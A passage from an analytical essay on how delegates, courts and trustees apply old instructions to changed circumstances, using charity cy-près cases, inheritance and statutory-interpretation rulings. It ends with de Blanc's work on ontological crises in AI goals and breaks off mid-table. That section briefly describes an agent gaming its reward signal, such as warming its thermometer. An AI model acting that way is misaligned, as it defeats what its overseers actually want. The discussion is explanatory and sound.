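Under section 67, the court must then consider the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of a purpose close to the original one, and the need for a purpose that is useful now. The Act does not rank these. If a court has already changed a fund's purpose, "original purposes" means the current ones. If McGregor's money had gone to her son's last home under an English scheme, a court replacing the home would have looked for something close to the home, not to the Auxiliary. It would still have had to consider the spirit of her gift, but each substitution could take the money a little further from what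 she wrote.

The Uniform Trust Code, an American model law like the Uniform Probate Code, goes further in favour of charity. Under Maine's version (Maine Legislature, *MRS Title 18-B, §413. Cy pres*), if a charitable purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful, the trust does not fail and the property does not return to the donor's successors. A court may redirect the property in a manner "consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes". Section 413 does not mention a general charitable intention, but Lopez (2009) explains in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* that its drafters meant courts to presume one, so anyone who opposes cy-près must now prove that the donor cared only about the named purpose.

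### Francis Jackson's will

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861. He left $10,000 to nine trustees, including the campaigners William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, to pay for books, newspapers, speeches and "such other means" as they thought would create "a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery". He left the same trustees $2,000 to benefit slaves who escaped from the slaveholding states. He left another $5,000 for a campaign for women's right to vote and other civil rights.

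His executor asked the Massachusetts court whether these gifts were valid. The lawyers argued the case in 1863 and again in November 1865. While the judges were still considering it, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the United States, so the court heard a third argument in March 1866 about how the amendment affected the gifts.

Some of Jackson's heirs claimed the money. Their lawyers argued that he had wanted to free the slaves, not to "educate, feed, clothe or transport" them. Since the slaves were now free, they said, nothing remained to be done. They also attacked cy-près as a doctrine for "a government of men, and not for a government of laws".

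Gray, who wrote the court's opinion, rejected the claim. The gifts had taken effect when Jackson died, and his trustees could lawfully have carried them out then, so it did not matter that the executor still held the money when slavery ended.

Gray also found that Jackson had set no end date for the anti-slavery trust. Jackson hoped that its trustees would become "a permanent organization". He expressed the same hope for the women's rights trustees, but only "until the rights of women shall be established equal with those of men". This is the best evidence in the will for Gray's view, because the two sentences are so alike that the omission of "until" from the first looks deliberate. The heirs could have replied that the phrase "put an end to" already describes an end point.

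Gray's last argument was that Jackson's purposes were unfinished. He took the immediate purpose to be the moral education of the public and the ultimate one to be a better life for black Americans. He wrote that moral education would be useful as long as people were selfish, cruel or indifferent to the weak. On that reading, nothing could have completed Jackson's immediate purpose, just as almost nothing could have ended the purposes of Midworth's animal charities. The will gives better support for the ultimate purpose. Jackson had left money to help fugitives directly, so he evidently cared about enslaved people as well as about ending slavery.

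The women's rights gift failed because the court held that a trust to change the law is not charitable. The third of the residue that was eventually to go to the same campaign would therefore pass to the heirs. Jackson had paid the $5,000 to the campaign's treasurer during his lifetime.

### Where Jackson's money went

The court had John Codman, a court official called a master, draw up a plan for each of the two anti-slavery funds. Only $1,049.90 of the fugitives' fund was left. On the trustees' unanimous advice, Codman proposed spending it on needy people of African descent in and around Boston. The judges agreed, but added that people who had escaped from slavery should have preference.

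Seven of the nine trustees had accepted the post, and they disagreed about the larger fund. Three wanted to give all the remaining money to the New England branch of the American Freedmen's Union Commission, which ran schools for former slaves across the South. The other four wanted to use part of it to support the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper that now campaigned for equal political rights and the impeachment of the president.

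Codman chose the schools because he thought that a paper with at most 3,000 readers would do little for former slaves, and that what Jackson had wanted newspapers to achieve had happened without his money. In his view, educating the former slaves for self-government was the nearest thing to freeing them. The court approved his plan with small changes. It replaced the states "recently in rebellion" with the states where slavery had been abolished, which added places such as Kentucky that had kept slavery without joining the rebellion.

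The dispute continued after this decree. In *Attorney General v. Garrison*, four trustees, including Phillips and the testator's brother Edmund, argued that the schools should get no more than $5,000. The judges unanimously held that the whole sum had to go to the society's schools.

Gray's reasons for saving the fund do not fit very well with how the money was used. He had relied partly on the public's continuing need for moral education, but the money went to teach former slaves, who did not need persuading that slavery was wrong. The four trustees also had a serious claim to know what Jackson wanted, since he had picked them and left the choice of means to them. Their difficulty was partly legal. The court had just held that a campaign to change the law is not a charity, and the copies of the *Standard* that Codman sent to the judges were full of such campaigning. The rules about what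 counts as charitable had therefore excluded some of the purposes closest to Jackson's before anyone compared them.

### Captives, settlers and lepers

In his 1723 will, Thomas Betton left the residue of his estate to the Ironmongers' Company, a London trade guild. Half of the income was to ransom British slaves in Turkey or Barbary (the North African coast). A quarter was for Church of England charity schools in London. The last quarter was for a chaplain and the company's own poor, in return for the company's trouble.

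The company found few captives, so the half of the income meant for ransoms piled up. According to the City of London Livery Companies Commission's *Report on the Charities of the Ironmongers' Company*, the unspent money had grown by June 1827 to about £85,000 of government stock and an estate in Essex. In 1829 the Attorney General asked the Court of Chancery to find a new use for it.

Settling the question took 17 years. In 1833 the court put aside £7,000 of the stock in case anyone captured more British subjects. In 1839 a judge, Lord Langdale, assigned the rest to London schools and the company's own poor. In January 1841 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, chose Church of England charity schools throughout England and Wales instead, and the House of Lords upheld his decision in 1844. Under the final scheme of 1846, about £5,000 a year went to schools in 26 dioceses, with no more than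 £20 for any one school. The lawyers' bills came to nearly £10,000, most of which was paid from the charity's funds. The Charity Commission's *Mr Thomas Betton's Charity (Educational)* shows that the money is still for schools that give religious instruction on Church of England or Welsh Anglican principles.

Bryan Mullanphy's fund lost its purpose more gradually. He died in June 1851 and left a third of his property to the City of St Louis to help poor immigrants and travellers who stopped there on their way to settle in the West. *No Use for $1,500,000 Fund*, a 1916 newspaper report, states that the gift had tripled in value from $500,000. It earned about $38,000 a year, but the trustees had found only $2,141 of relief to give in the previous year, under 6 per cent of the income.

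Some travellers still qualified, so the purpose had not failed completely. In *City of St. Louis v. McAllister*, a trial court had decreed that the surplus income should help needy emigrants and travellers in St Louis wherever they were going, with preference for families. Opponents objected that this was a new charity, and that cy-près should wait until the old purpose had failed entirely. In *Thatcher v. Lewis*, the heirs later argued that Mullanphy had shown no general charitable intention and that the surplus was theirs. The trial court ruled against them, according to *Thatcher v. St. Louis* (1934), another report of that case. Modern statutes address such surpluses more directly. The English Act covers purposes that use only part of the money, and Lopez reports that the American drafters added the word "wasteful" for funds that had become too large for their purpose.

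Diseases can disappear too. Gray describes a hospital that Queen Elizabeth I founded for forty lepers. When leprosy had almost died out in England and only three members of the hospital remained, Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, approved a plan to spend its revenues on a general infirmary. The infirmary had to give preference to any leper who applied. Another donor gave land in 1687 to be kept ready as a hospital and burial ground for plague victims. A judge later held that the gift was still a valid charity, although there had been no plague in England for more than 180 years.

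In several of these cases the court preserved a small part of the original purpose. Lepers had priority at the infirmary, escaped slaves had priority in Boston, and about 8 per cent of Betton's accumulated stock remained available for captives. Such provisions are sensible where a danger could return, because they cost little and still provide help if the danger was declared over too soon.

### What "near" measures

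A new purpose can resemble the old one by serving the same people, using the same method, operating in the same place or pursuing the same deeper aim. It can also match something else the donor chose to support. Jackson's larger fund and Betton's could each go to different new purposes depending on which comparison is used. Some of the possibilities in the table came up in court, and others are hypothetical.

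| What stays the same | Jackson's fund against slavery | Betton's fund for captives |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Schools for former slaves (the court's choice) | Help for British seamen |
| The method | Newspapers and lectures for equal rights | Buying the freedom of slaves held elsewhere |
| The place | Moral education anywhere in the United States | Help for British subjects in trouble in North Africa |
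| The deeper aim, if it was to end slavery | A campaign against slavery in Cuba or Brazil, where it was still legal | Schools for people freed from slavery in British colonies |
| The donor's other wishes | Help for needy people who had escaped slavery | Church of England schools (the court's choice) |

In Betton's case, the master who reviewed the options in 1839 considered the schools for freed slaves that Lady Mico's charity already ran. She had left £1,000 in 1670 "to redeem poor slaves", and the sum had grown about a hundredfold by 1827. After Parliament abolished slavery in the colonies, the Court of Chancery spent her money on educating the freed people. Gray relied on her case when he put Jackson's money to a similar use.

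Mico's and Betton's funds were both for ransoming slaves, but Mico's went to schools for freed people in the colonies and Betton's to parish schools in England and Wales. According to Gray, Cottenham's reason was that Mico had not restricted which slaves her money could help, whereas Betton had specified those in Turkey and Barbary. Betton's restriction suggests that he cared more about his countrymen than about slavery in general, but funding a parish school in Carlisle is still not close to ransoming a captive in Algiers. The master had also suggested some help for naval charities, particularly for men who had fought at the battle of Algiers and their families. A charity for British seamen seems closer to Betton's purpose, because it would have served his countrymen and protected people exposed to the danger he had in mind.

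The lawyers who defended the parish schools argued from the rest of Betton's will that the only charitable purposes he had chosen for their own sake were captives and Church schools, because the quarter for the company was payment for its work. They also argued that the schools should be all over the country, because captives could have come from any part of Britain. This is a reasonable way to find something Betton liked, but he may not have seen one cause as a substitute for the other, just as someone who gives to a lifeboat and an opera house may not want the opera house to receive the lifeboat's money.

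Courts do not always follow the deeper aim either. John Snell, an Episcopalian who died in 1679, left land to educate Scotsmen at Oxford on condition that they became clergymen and went back to Scotland. At the time, the established Church of Scotland had bishops, as Snell wished. It became Presbyterian after the Revolution of 1688, and Snell's heir claimed the land. The Court of Chancery kept the scholarships for Scotsmen at Oxford, but a scheme of 1744 did not require them to become clergymen. Scottish Episcopalians later tried to change this, but the House of Lords rejected their claim in 1848, and the scholarships continued without the purpose Snell had given for them.

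A delegate can sometimes learn from the instruction which resemblance matters most. Jackson let his trustees use any means they thought would work, so he probably cared less about newspapers than about what they might achieve. Snell specified the university, the nationality and the career, so it is harder to tell which he would have given up first. Mullanphy named a place, a hardship and a destination. The decree for travellers in general dropped the destination, which seems the smallest change because a family stranded in St Louis needs the same food and shelter whichever way it is travelling.

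### How far judges can choose for themselves

When several purposes are close to the original in different ways, a judge may be tempted to choose the one he likes best. In the notorious English case *Da Costa v. De Pas*, a man had left money for an assembly to read the Jewish law, a purpose that was illegal at the time, and the money went to support a Christian chapel. In 1855, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court quoted the jurist Joseph Story's statement that judges had once pushed cy-près to "a most extravagant length".

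Gray answered that *Da Costa* involved the king's power to dispose of illegal charitable gifts as he wished, even against the donor's stated intention, a power no Massachusetts court had inherited. A judge using ordinary cy-près had to follow the donor's intention, and could not change a workable gift for reasons of policy or convenience. The trustees and the Attorney General could also propose plans and object to the master's report.

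This reply is right about the worst cases, but the courts' treatment of Betton's will shows how much choice remains. The will did constrain the judges. The Ironmongers' Company, for example, wanted part of the captives' money for its own poor. According to Gray, Cottenham chose schools across the country instead because Betton had limited his other gifts, but not the one for captives, to people in London. Still, the will was more useful for ruling purposes out than for selecting one, and Langdale and Cottenham reached different answers.

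Lopez argues that American reformers have since loosened even these limits. The Uniform Trust Code requires only that the new purpose be "consistent" with the donor's. Its drafters worked closely with those of the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law. Under the *Restatement*, the new purpose need not be the nearest possible, and a court should prefer the more useful of reasonably similar purposes. Lopez suggests that a judge could now defend the outcome in *Da Costa* by pointing out that the Jewish assembly and the Christian chapel both promote education. That reading seems extreme, because a gift for teaching one religion is not obviously consistent with teaching another. But he is right that a judge who may choose the more useful purpose has more room for personal opinion than one who must find the nearest.

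Lopez also shows that a judge can set aside a donor's own second choice. In a 2002 Maryland case, a donor had left a home money to build a building for white patients, and directed that the money go to a university hospital if the gift was "not acceptable". The appeal court removed the unlawful racial restriction and gave the money to the home. Lopez thinks the university hospital should have received it.

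Lopez would have courts presume that a donor cared only about the named purpose unless someone proves otherwise. This would protect people like the testator who wanted to save one magazine, but it would defeat the wishes of donors who had wider aims and never wrote them down. The drafters of the Code assumed that most donors would rather see their money go to another charity than to distant heirs. Lopez calls that speculative, but his own presumption would also leave courts to guess when the documents are silent. A better safeguard may be to require judges to explain which resemblance they rely on and what evidence shows that the donor cared about it. Codman explained the resemblance he relied on when he compared the schools with the newspaper, and his reasons are easier to criticise because he wrote them down.

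### Success and irrelevance

Jackson's and Mullanphy's bequests both had money left with no obvious use, but only Jackson's purpose had been fulfilled. The Thirteenth Amendment achieved what he had asked for, and he would have celebrated it. Mullanphy wanted to relieve poor travellers, and would hardly have seen it as a success that fewer of them were passing through St Louis on their way west.

The *Charities Act 2011* distinguishes a purpose that has been fulfilled from one that has stopped being a suitable use of the money, but a court can redirect the fund in either case. The difference matters more to a delegate trying to follow the donor's wishes. If a purpose has become irrelevant, other people may still have the need behind it, and the delegate can look for them, but if the purpose has succeeded, the donor may have no wish left to carry out. This is why the heirs had a strong argument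 against Jackson's trustees, though it would have been stronger if Jackson had not also left money to help fugitives.

To continue the work after the donor's goal is achieved, a delegate needs evidence that the donor saw that goal as a step towards something else. A donor who gave money to abolish slavery because it was a sin might have considered the matter closed in 1865, but one who gave because slavery kept people poor and ignorant would have wanted the work to go on.

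It matters little whether the donor's money caused the success. Codman noted that slavery had ended without Jackson's fund, but Jackson had wanted slavery to end, presumably whether or not his money helped. Betton's wish also came true by other means. By 1829, treaties with Turkey and the Barbary states prohibited the trade in slaves, so the captives he had worried about no longer needed a ransom. However, his fund built up for so long that it looked like a failure.

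Whether a purpose has succeeded also depends on how broadly the delegate describes it. Legal ownership of human beings ended in the United States in 1865, but the Thirteenth Amendment still allows involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime. Jackson's trustees, while agreeing on these facts, might have disagreed about whether such servitude was a remaining part of slavery or a separate evil, depending on how broadly they defined "slavery".

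## Old words applied to new technologies and redrawn groups of people

Francis Jackson's trustees might have disagreed about whether "slavery" covered prison labour, but none could have doubted that it covered a Georgia cotton plantation in 1860. As with other boundary shifts, only the newer cases are in doubt. These can arise when a new technology appears or when lawmakers redraw a territory or a group of people.

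### Three possible dates

A delegate could give a term the meaning it had when the principal signed the document, the meaning it had when the principal died, or the meaning it has when payment is due. English law uses different dates for different parts of a will. Under the Wills Act 1837, a gift of "all my land" normally covers the land a testator owned at death, including any she bought after signing. A gift to "my brother's wife", however, normally goes to the woman who was his wife when the testator signed, even if the brother has since remarried.

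A gift to a group such as "my grandchildren" can include people born after it was made, so a grandson born in 1990 can share in a trust that his grandfather set up in 1969. But the delegate still needs a test for who counts as a grandchild, and people's ideas about that may have changed between the signing and the payment.

### Two sons of a dead father

In *Matter of Martin B*, Roth (2007) had to find such a test for a technology the principal had not foreseen. On December 31, 1969, a man the court called Martin B. signed seven trust agreements. While his wife Abigail lived, the trustees could pay money to his "issue" as they saw fit. She could choose who would receive the rest at her death, mainly from among his "issue" or "descendants". If she made no choice, it would go to Martin's issue or, under some of the trusts, to the issue of his son James.

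James developed Hodgkin's lymphoma and had a semen sample frozen, which his wife Nancy would control if he died. He died childless in January 2001, and Martin died six months later. Nancy used the sample to have one son in October 2004 and another in August 2006. The trustees then asked the New York County Surrogate's Court whether the boys were Martin's issue.

The answer may depend on which of the three dates is used. In 1969 Martin could hardly have had such children in mind. By his death in 2001 the technology was available, but the boys had not been conceived. When the trustees went to court, both boys were alive, and several American states had laws that recognised children like them.

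New York's inheritance law seemed to count against the boys because a child conceived after a parent's death could not inherit from that parent unless the parent's will provided for it. The legislature had confirmed this rule in 2006 so that executors could identify the heirs and finish their work. Roth said the rule covered a testator's own children, not a grandfather's trust. There was also less need for a quick answer, since the trusts had to continue until Abigail died. No more of James's children could be conceived, because the laboratory had destroyed the rest of his semen.

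Roth ruled that the boys were Martin's issue and descendants. She relied partly on the general direction of family law. New York already treated a child conceived with a donor's sperm as the husband's if he had consented in writing, and its highest court had let adopted children share in family trusts. Roth took the principle to be that if a person regards a child as his own, the law should treat the child as his too. She also relied on the trusts themselves. Martin had wanted his sons' families to benefit equally, and she inferred that he meant "all members of his bloodline" to have a share.

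The second argument, the only one about Martin, is fairly good. If James had fathered the boys in 1999, they would have qualified, and nothing in the trusts suggests that Martin would have minded the delay. The two arguments can conflict. If James and Nancy had used a donor's sperm, their child would have been James's under the family-law principle but outside Martin's bloodline. Roth did not have to choose between the arguments because the boys met both tests.

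Roth handled unforeseen cases unevenly. New York and the District of Columbia, whose law governed six of the trusts, had old statutes that let "posthumous children" share in gifts to a person's issue. Read literally, the statutes covered the boys. Roth thought the legislatures had presumably meant only children already in the womb when the father died, since nobody then imagined any others. Yet she did not limit Martin's words to the children he could have imagined. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as the evidence that he wanted equality, but she did not explain it. Nobody opposed the application, so she heard no argument from relatives who stood to lose money.

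### Consent and deadlines

Roth sent her decision to the state legislature's judiciary committees and asked for a statute. Other states had already tried to balance the child's interests against the need to close an estate. In Louisiana, a child could inherit if the father had consented in writing and the child was born within three years of his death. California required written consent, a named person to control the material, and conception within two years. Florida required the parent to have provided for the child in a will.

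These deadlines would have prevented both of Nancy's sons from inheriting from James in Louisiana or California, because the elder was born three years and nine months after his father died. A legislature can choose such a deadline for convenience, without claiming that any particular parent wanted it, but a court trying to find one man's intention has no similar basis for picking two years or three.

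New York has since passed its own law. The New York State Senate's *Inheritance by children conceived after the death of an intended parent* includes such a child in gifts to the parent's "issue", "children" or "descendants" if the child meets certain requirements, which Jonathan Rikoon, a New York lawyer, describes as very specific. But the provision concerns documents that the parent created. Martin was the grandfather, so it would not directly have answered the question about his trusts.

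### Newspapers without paper

Statutes also outlive the people who wrote them. British judges normally treat a statute as *always speaking*, interpreting it in light of changes since its enactment, even if nobody could have foreseen them. In 1997, for example, the House of Lords held that "bodily harm" in an Act of 1861 included psychiatric illness.

Hamblen and Burrows (2023) explained the limits of this approach in a tax case, *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue*. Britain charges value added tax on most goods and services, but printed newspapers have been zero-rated since the tax began in 1973. News Corp, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*, argued that the zero rate also covered the digital editions it sold between 2010 and 2016. A tribunal had found that these editions had essentially the same content as the printed papers. It had also found that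 the relief was meant to promote literacy, spread knowledge and support informed public debate, and digital editions serve all these purposes.

All five judges of the UK Supreme Court rejected the company's argument. European law had allowed Britain to keep the zero rates it had at the end of 1975 but not to extend them, and it required judges to read tax exemptions strictly. Hamblen and Burrows therefore asked what people in 1975 would have thought defined a newspaper. They concluded that it was physically printed and that the buyer could read it without a separate device. They wrote that if a television had been able to display a copy of a newspaper in 1975, people would have called it a form of television news. The relief could cover papers with colour photographs or papers printed on some new material, but not digital editions, which were different in kind.

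The result depended heavily on which features the judges treated as essential. News Corp's lawyer had proposed a different pair, that a newspaper appears in editions and that it contains edited news. Every newspaper in 1975 had all four features, so the judges could not tell from usage at the time which ones mattered. The European rules gave them a reason to prefer the narrower definition, but few private instructions are subject to similar rules. Suppose a woman left money in 1972 to buy newspapers for a village reading room, and the local paper now appears only online. She was trying to inform the villagers, so a subscription and a tablet would probably be a better use of her money than a printed paper from another county.

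### Meaning and application

Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but thought the always-speaking principle was too general to be useful. He distinguished four kinds of change and treated each differently.

| What has changed | Example | Leggatt's approach |
|---|---|---|
| The language | A law of 1487 required a jury of "twelve sad men", when "sad" meant sober | Keep the old meaning |
| Social values | A law of 1689 banned "cruel and unusual" punishments | Apply today's standards |
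| Scientific knowledge | "Bodily harm" in the 1861 Act | Apply today's knowledge |
| Technology | Bicycles appeared after laws about "carriages" | Assume nothing either way, and look at the law's purpose |

Victorian judges held that a bicycle was a carriage under a law against furious driving but not under a law that imposed a road toll. They had a reason to read the first law more broadly, since it protected the public rather than charging them money.

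Leggatt argued that a word's meaning should stay fixed while the things it applies to can change. "Cruel" means what it meant in 1689, but people now count more punishments as cruel. Similarly, a bicycle can be a carriage without any change in the meaning of "carriage". This distinction makes it easier to choose a date, because a delegate can take the meaning from the day of signing and apply it to the facts on the day of payment.

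The distinction doesn't settle the hardest cases. Leggatt accepted that "newspaper" could have a narrow sense that requires print or a broad one that includes digital editions, and that ordinary usage doesn't determine which is meant. Martin's word "issue" is similarly open. In 1969 it could have meant everyone genetically descended from him or only those whose parents were alive at their conception, so a delegate who fixes the meaning at that date is still left with both possibilities.

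Leggatt's rule about values is also less suitable for wills. He reasoned that Parliament expects attitudes to change and would not want to hold later generations to outdated ones. A testator is giving away her own property and may want her own standards to apply. If she left money in 1950 to grandchildren who led "respectable" lives, she may have meant to exclude any whose conduct offended her, even if few people would object to it now. A court might refuse to enforce some such conditions on other grounds, but it could hardly claim that she meant the standards of 2026.

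### Why a testator needs more help than Parliament

If a court reads a statute too narrowly, Parliament can amend it. In May 2020 the British government extended the zero rate of VAT to electronic newspapers, but not to those made up wholly or mainly of advertising or of audio or video. The judges could not have made those exceptions by interpreting the word "newspapers", and their narrow reading left the decision to people who could consider the cost and choose the details.

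If a court reads a dead person's words too narrowly, nobody is left to make the decision. Hamblen and Burrows defend the always-speaking approach partly because Parliament could not realistically keep every statute up to date, and that reason applies even more strongly to a dead person, who can no longer amend anything.

The limits on this approach apply less strongly to a will. In an earlier case quoted in both judgments, Lord Wilberforce said that judges must not fill gaps in a statute by asking what Parliament would have done about a problem it had not considered. Otherwise they would be making law for everyone without having been elected. A delegate who asks what Martin would have done about his grandsons is only trying to distribute Martin's money. Judges ask a similar question whenever they use cy-près.

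However, a testator can amend her will until she dies. If she knew about a new technology for 20 years and left her wording alone, perhaps she was content with how it would apply. This supports using the date of death, but only if she noticed the problem. Martin outlived James by only six months, and Roth does not mention in the opinion whether Martin knew about the frozen semen.

### Wills and legal changes of gender

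Lawmakers sometimes change a classification themselves and have to decide how the change affects older documents. Under the UK's *Gender Recognition Act 2004*, an adult who meets certain conditions can obtain a gender recognition certificate. Section 9 provides that the person's gender then becomes the acquired gender "for all purposes", including the interpretation of documents written before the certificate. Parliament made exceptions, including one concerning wills.

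Section 15 of the *Gender Recognition Act 2004* states that a person's change of gender under the Act does not affect who receives property under a will made before the "appointed day", which *The Gender Recognition Act 2004 (Commencement) Order 2005* set as 4 April 2005. The general rule applies to later wills, and the official note on section 15 illustrates it with a gift to an "eldest daughter".

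Suppose a mother leaves her house to her "eldest daughter". She has two daughters and an older child who was registered as a boy at birth and obtains a certificate in the female gender before the mother dies. The elder of the two daughters inherits the house if the mother signed her will in March 2005, but the older child inherits it if she signed in May 2005. Section 15 can also protect someone who obtains a certificate. A person who was to inherit as "my daughter" under a 1990 will keeps the gift after acquiring the male gender.

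If the daughter loses the house under the later will, she can apply under section 18 to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland (*Gender Recognition Act 2004 Explanatory Notes*, 2004). If the court thinks it just, it can order the person who benefited to pay her a lump sum or transfer property to her. Section 17 protects trustees, who need not find out whether anyone has a certificate before they distribute property.

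Parliament therefore chose the date of signing, presumably because people who signed before April 2005 could not have relied on the new rule, while later testators could define their terms if they disliked it. A mother who signed in 2003 and died in 2023 would have had 18 years to reconsider, but the old rule would still apply to her will. Ireland's *Gender Recognition Act 2015* has a similar provision, and an earlier will keeps its earlier date for this purpose even if the testator later confirms it in a codicil (a formal amendment). Without that rule, a codicil that only replaced an executor might have changed who inherited.

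### What *For Women Scotland* decided

Hodge, Rose and Simler (2025), in *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers*, considered how section 9 affects the Equality Act 2010, the main British statute against discrimination. The Scottish Parliament had set a target for women to make up half of the non-executive members of certain public boards. Under government guidance, a trans woman with a certificate counted towards the target. For Women Scotland, a feminist campaign group, argued that "woman" in the Equality Act referred to biological sex. The Scottish ministers argued that the words "for all purposes" in the 2004 Act meant that "woman" also included people whose certificates recognised them as women. Two Scottish courts had agreed with the ministers.

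All five Supreme Court judges agreed with the campaign group, holding that "man", "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act mean biological sex and that the guidance was wrong. Section 9 does not apply where other legislation is inconsistent with it, and the judges thought that the Equality Act would not work coherently on the ministers' reading. Its provisions on pregnancy, for example, assume that women are the people who can become pregnant. The judges rejected the argument, made by the ministers and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, that only express words or a strictly necessary implication could displace section 9.

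Hodge and colleagues limited their decision to the Equality Act, writing that it was not their role to settle the public debate about the meaning of sex or gender, or to define "woman" outside that Act. They rejected the campaign group's argument that section 9 no longer had much use, and said that courts must look at the wording, context and policy of any other statute it might affect. They also held that the Equality Act still protects trans people against discrimination because of gender reassignment and, in some circumstances, against sex discrimination.

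The judges did not interpret a will, and they mentioned succession only in a list of matters for which the 2004 Act makes special provision. The exception they relied on applies to legislation, not to wills. An executor handling a gift to an "eldest daughter" would therefore still start with sections 9, 15 and 18 of the Act.

### Cecil Rhodes's scholarships

Territories can also be redrawn. Cecil Rhodes, a mining magnate and colonial politician in southern Africa, died in 1902 and left money for scholarships at Oxford. A newspaper report from that April, held in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, lists the places that were to send students. Three scholarships a year were for Rhodesia, four for particular schools in South Africa, and one each for colonies including Natal, Newfoundland and New South Wales.

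Some of the later changes left the places in the will easy to identify. The Australian colonies, including New South Wales, became states of a federation in 1901, after Rhodes signed his main will but before he died. Natal became part of South Africa and Newfoundland part of Canada. A trustee could still identify all of these places. Rhodesia was harder. According to the Saïd Business School's *Cecil Rhodes and the Rhodes Trust*, the land Rhodes called Rhodesia is now Zimbabwe and Zambia. A delegate reading the will today would have to divide three scholarships a year between two countries, and the word "Rhodesia" gives no basis for dividing them.

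Parliament altered the German scholarships. The Spectator (1902) reported that the German Emperor was to nominate students for fifteen of them. Rhodes had hoped that friendship between Britain, Germany and the United States would keep the peace. After war broke out in 1914, the trustees could not pay the German scholars, and £3,750 a year was building up unspent, according to Hansard (1916), the record of parliamentary debates.

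Germany and its emperor still existed, so the words still referred to something, but the hope behind the gift had failed. The Otago Witness' *Rhodes Scholarships* (1916) reported a bill to revoke the German gift and create twelve scholarships within the British Empire. A speaker in the Commons objected that revoking the old trust would send the unspent money into the rest of Rhodes's estate, where it would no longer be reserved for education. According to the Dominion's *Rhodes Scholarships* (1916), the committee examining the bill preferred the Empire because Rhodes had often said that it should come first. But he had already provided for the Empire and had added the Germans for a different reason, so scholars from another foreign country might have been closer to what he wanted.

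Parliament passed the bill. If it had not, the trustees would have had nobody to make the nominations two years later, when the Emperor abdicated and his title no longer referred to anyone. A legislature can therefore sometimes amend a dead person's instructions, but few estates are important enough to get an Act of their own.

The four South African school scholarships are now changing too. In 2024 the Rhodes Trust decided to ask the Charity Commission to open them to candidates from all of South Africa, to comply with the Equality Act. The schools objected, and in 2026 the two sides agreed on a smaller change. The scholarship for the South African College School, for example, would also be open to pupils of two partner girls' schools and to graduates of the University of Cape Town. While it seeks approval, the Trust is paying for interim scholarships on the new terms from a separate fund.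 It has promised not to spend money from Rhodes's will trust on them until someone with the power to change the terms has done so.

### Wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion

A delegate that limits a term to the cases its author could have imagined will tend to leave out people the author would have welcomed. Martin's grandsons would have been left out if Roth had considered only the kinds of grandchildren that existed in 1969. The problem grows with time because new technologies and laws can produce more people the author did not foresee.

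A delegate that reads an old word in its current sense risks applying a category the principal never had in mind. Suppose an English landowner left his farm in 1900 to his "issue" because he wanted it to stay with his blood relatives. English law had no formal adoption until 1926, but it now generally treats adopted children as their adoptive parents' own. If a delegate used today's legal category, an adopted great-grandchild would have a claim to the farm. Some landowners would have welcomed this, but this one's reason for choosing the word counts against it.

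When the fund is fixed, wrongly excluding someone costs the rightful beneficiaries the same total amount as wrongly including someone. Suppose a trust divides £300,000 equally among "my grandchildren", and there are two undisputed grandchildren and one doubtful one. Excluding the third by mistake costs that person £100,000. Including the third by mistake costs the other two £50,000 each. If only the total matters, the delegate should include the third grandchild whenever the principal would more likely than not have done so.

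The delegate might think it worse for one person to lose everything than for two people to lose a third of their shares. Let *p* be the probability that the principal would have included the doubtful grandchild, and let *w* be how many times worse a wrongful exclusion is than a wrongful inclusion. The delegate should then include the grandchild if:

p × w > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + w)

If a wrongful exclusion is twice as bad as a wrongful inclusion, the threshold falls from a half to a third. But the landowner might have thought it much worse for the farm to leave the bloodline than for a descendant to miss a share, in which case *w* would be below one and the threshold above a half.

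A delegate has to estimate the probability from evidence about why the principal used the word, and a document that contains only the word "issue" provides little such evidence.

It also helps if the delegate can correct a mistake. Section 18 allows a court to compensate a daughter whom the general rule has displaced, so the result need not be all or nothing. Martin's trustees could make small payments during Abigail's lifetime and adjust later ones if new evidence about his wishes appeared. After her death they would have to distribute everything left, and money already paid to the wrong person would be much harder to recover.

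## Translating a goal into a new model of the world

Martin B. probably never thought about grandsons conceived after their father's death, but someone could have described them to him in words he knew. An artificial agent in an ontological crisis can have a harder problem, because its new model of the world may contain nothing that its goal mentions. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc imagined an agent that must keep a region of space at a set temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, as classical physics does. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model might not refer to them at all.

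Programmers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way and always tries to maximise a reward signal. De Blanc rejects this approach because the signal only stands in for what the programmers want, and the agent might manipulate whatever produces it. The temperature agent could warm its thermometer and leave the room cold. A trustee whose only goal was a receipt from the Auxiliary for Woodlands could print one.

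### Matching two models

De Blanc's alternative is to work out which states of the old model each state of the new one resembles, and to give it their value. He defines his method for *finite-state models*, which have a limited number of possible states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. The agent sees only the reading. Two kinds of table of probabilities, or matrices, describe such a model completely:

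- For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state.
- A sensor matrix A gives the chance of each reading in each state.

The agent has the same actions and sensors under both models, so only the states differ. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one.

The translation, which de Blanc calls φ, is *stochastic*, meaning that it can spread a new state over several old ones, for instance by treating it as half like state 2 and half like state 3. The value of a new state s′ is then the average of the old values, weighted by those shares:

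(U∘φ)(s′) = Σ φ(s, s′) × U(s), summed over the old states s

Here φ(s, s′) is the share of s′ that goes to s, and U∘φ means "apply φ, then U". De Blanc also defines a function from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not exactly reverse φ.

To choose the two functions, he tests how well each model can do the other's work. Suppose the agent wants to predict the effect of moving left in the new model. It can translate its present state into the old model, apply the old model's rule for moving left, and translate the result back. If φ and φ⁻¹ are good, the answer will be close to what the new model predicts directly. There are four comparisons of this kind:

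| What the model predicts directly | What the other model predicts after translation |
|---|---|
| New transitions, T₁ˣ | φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ |
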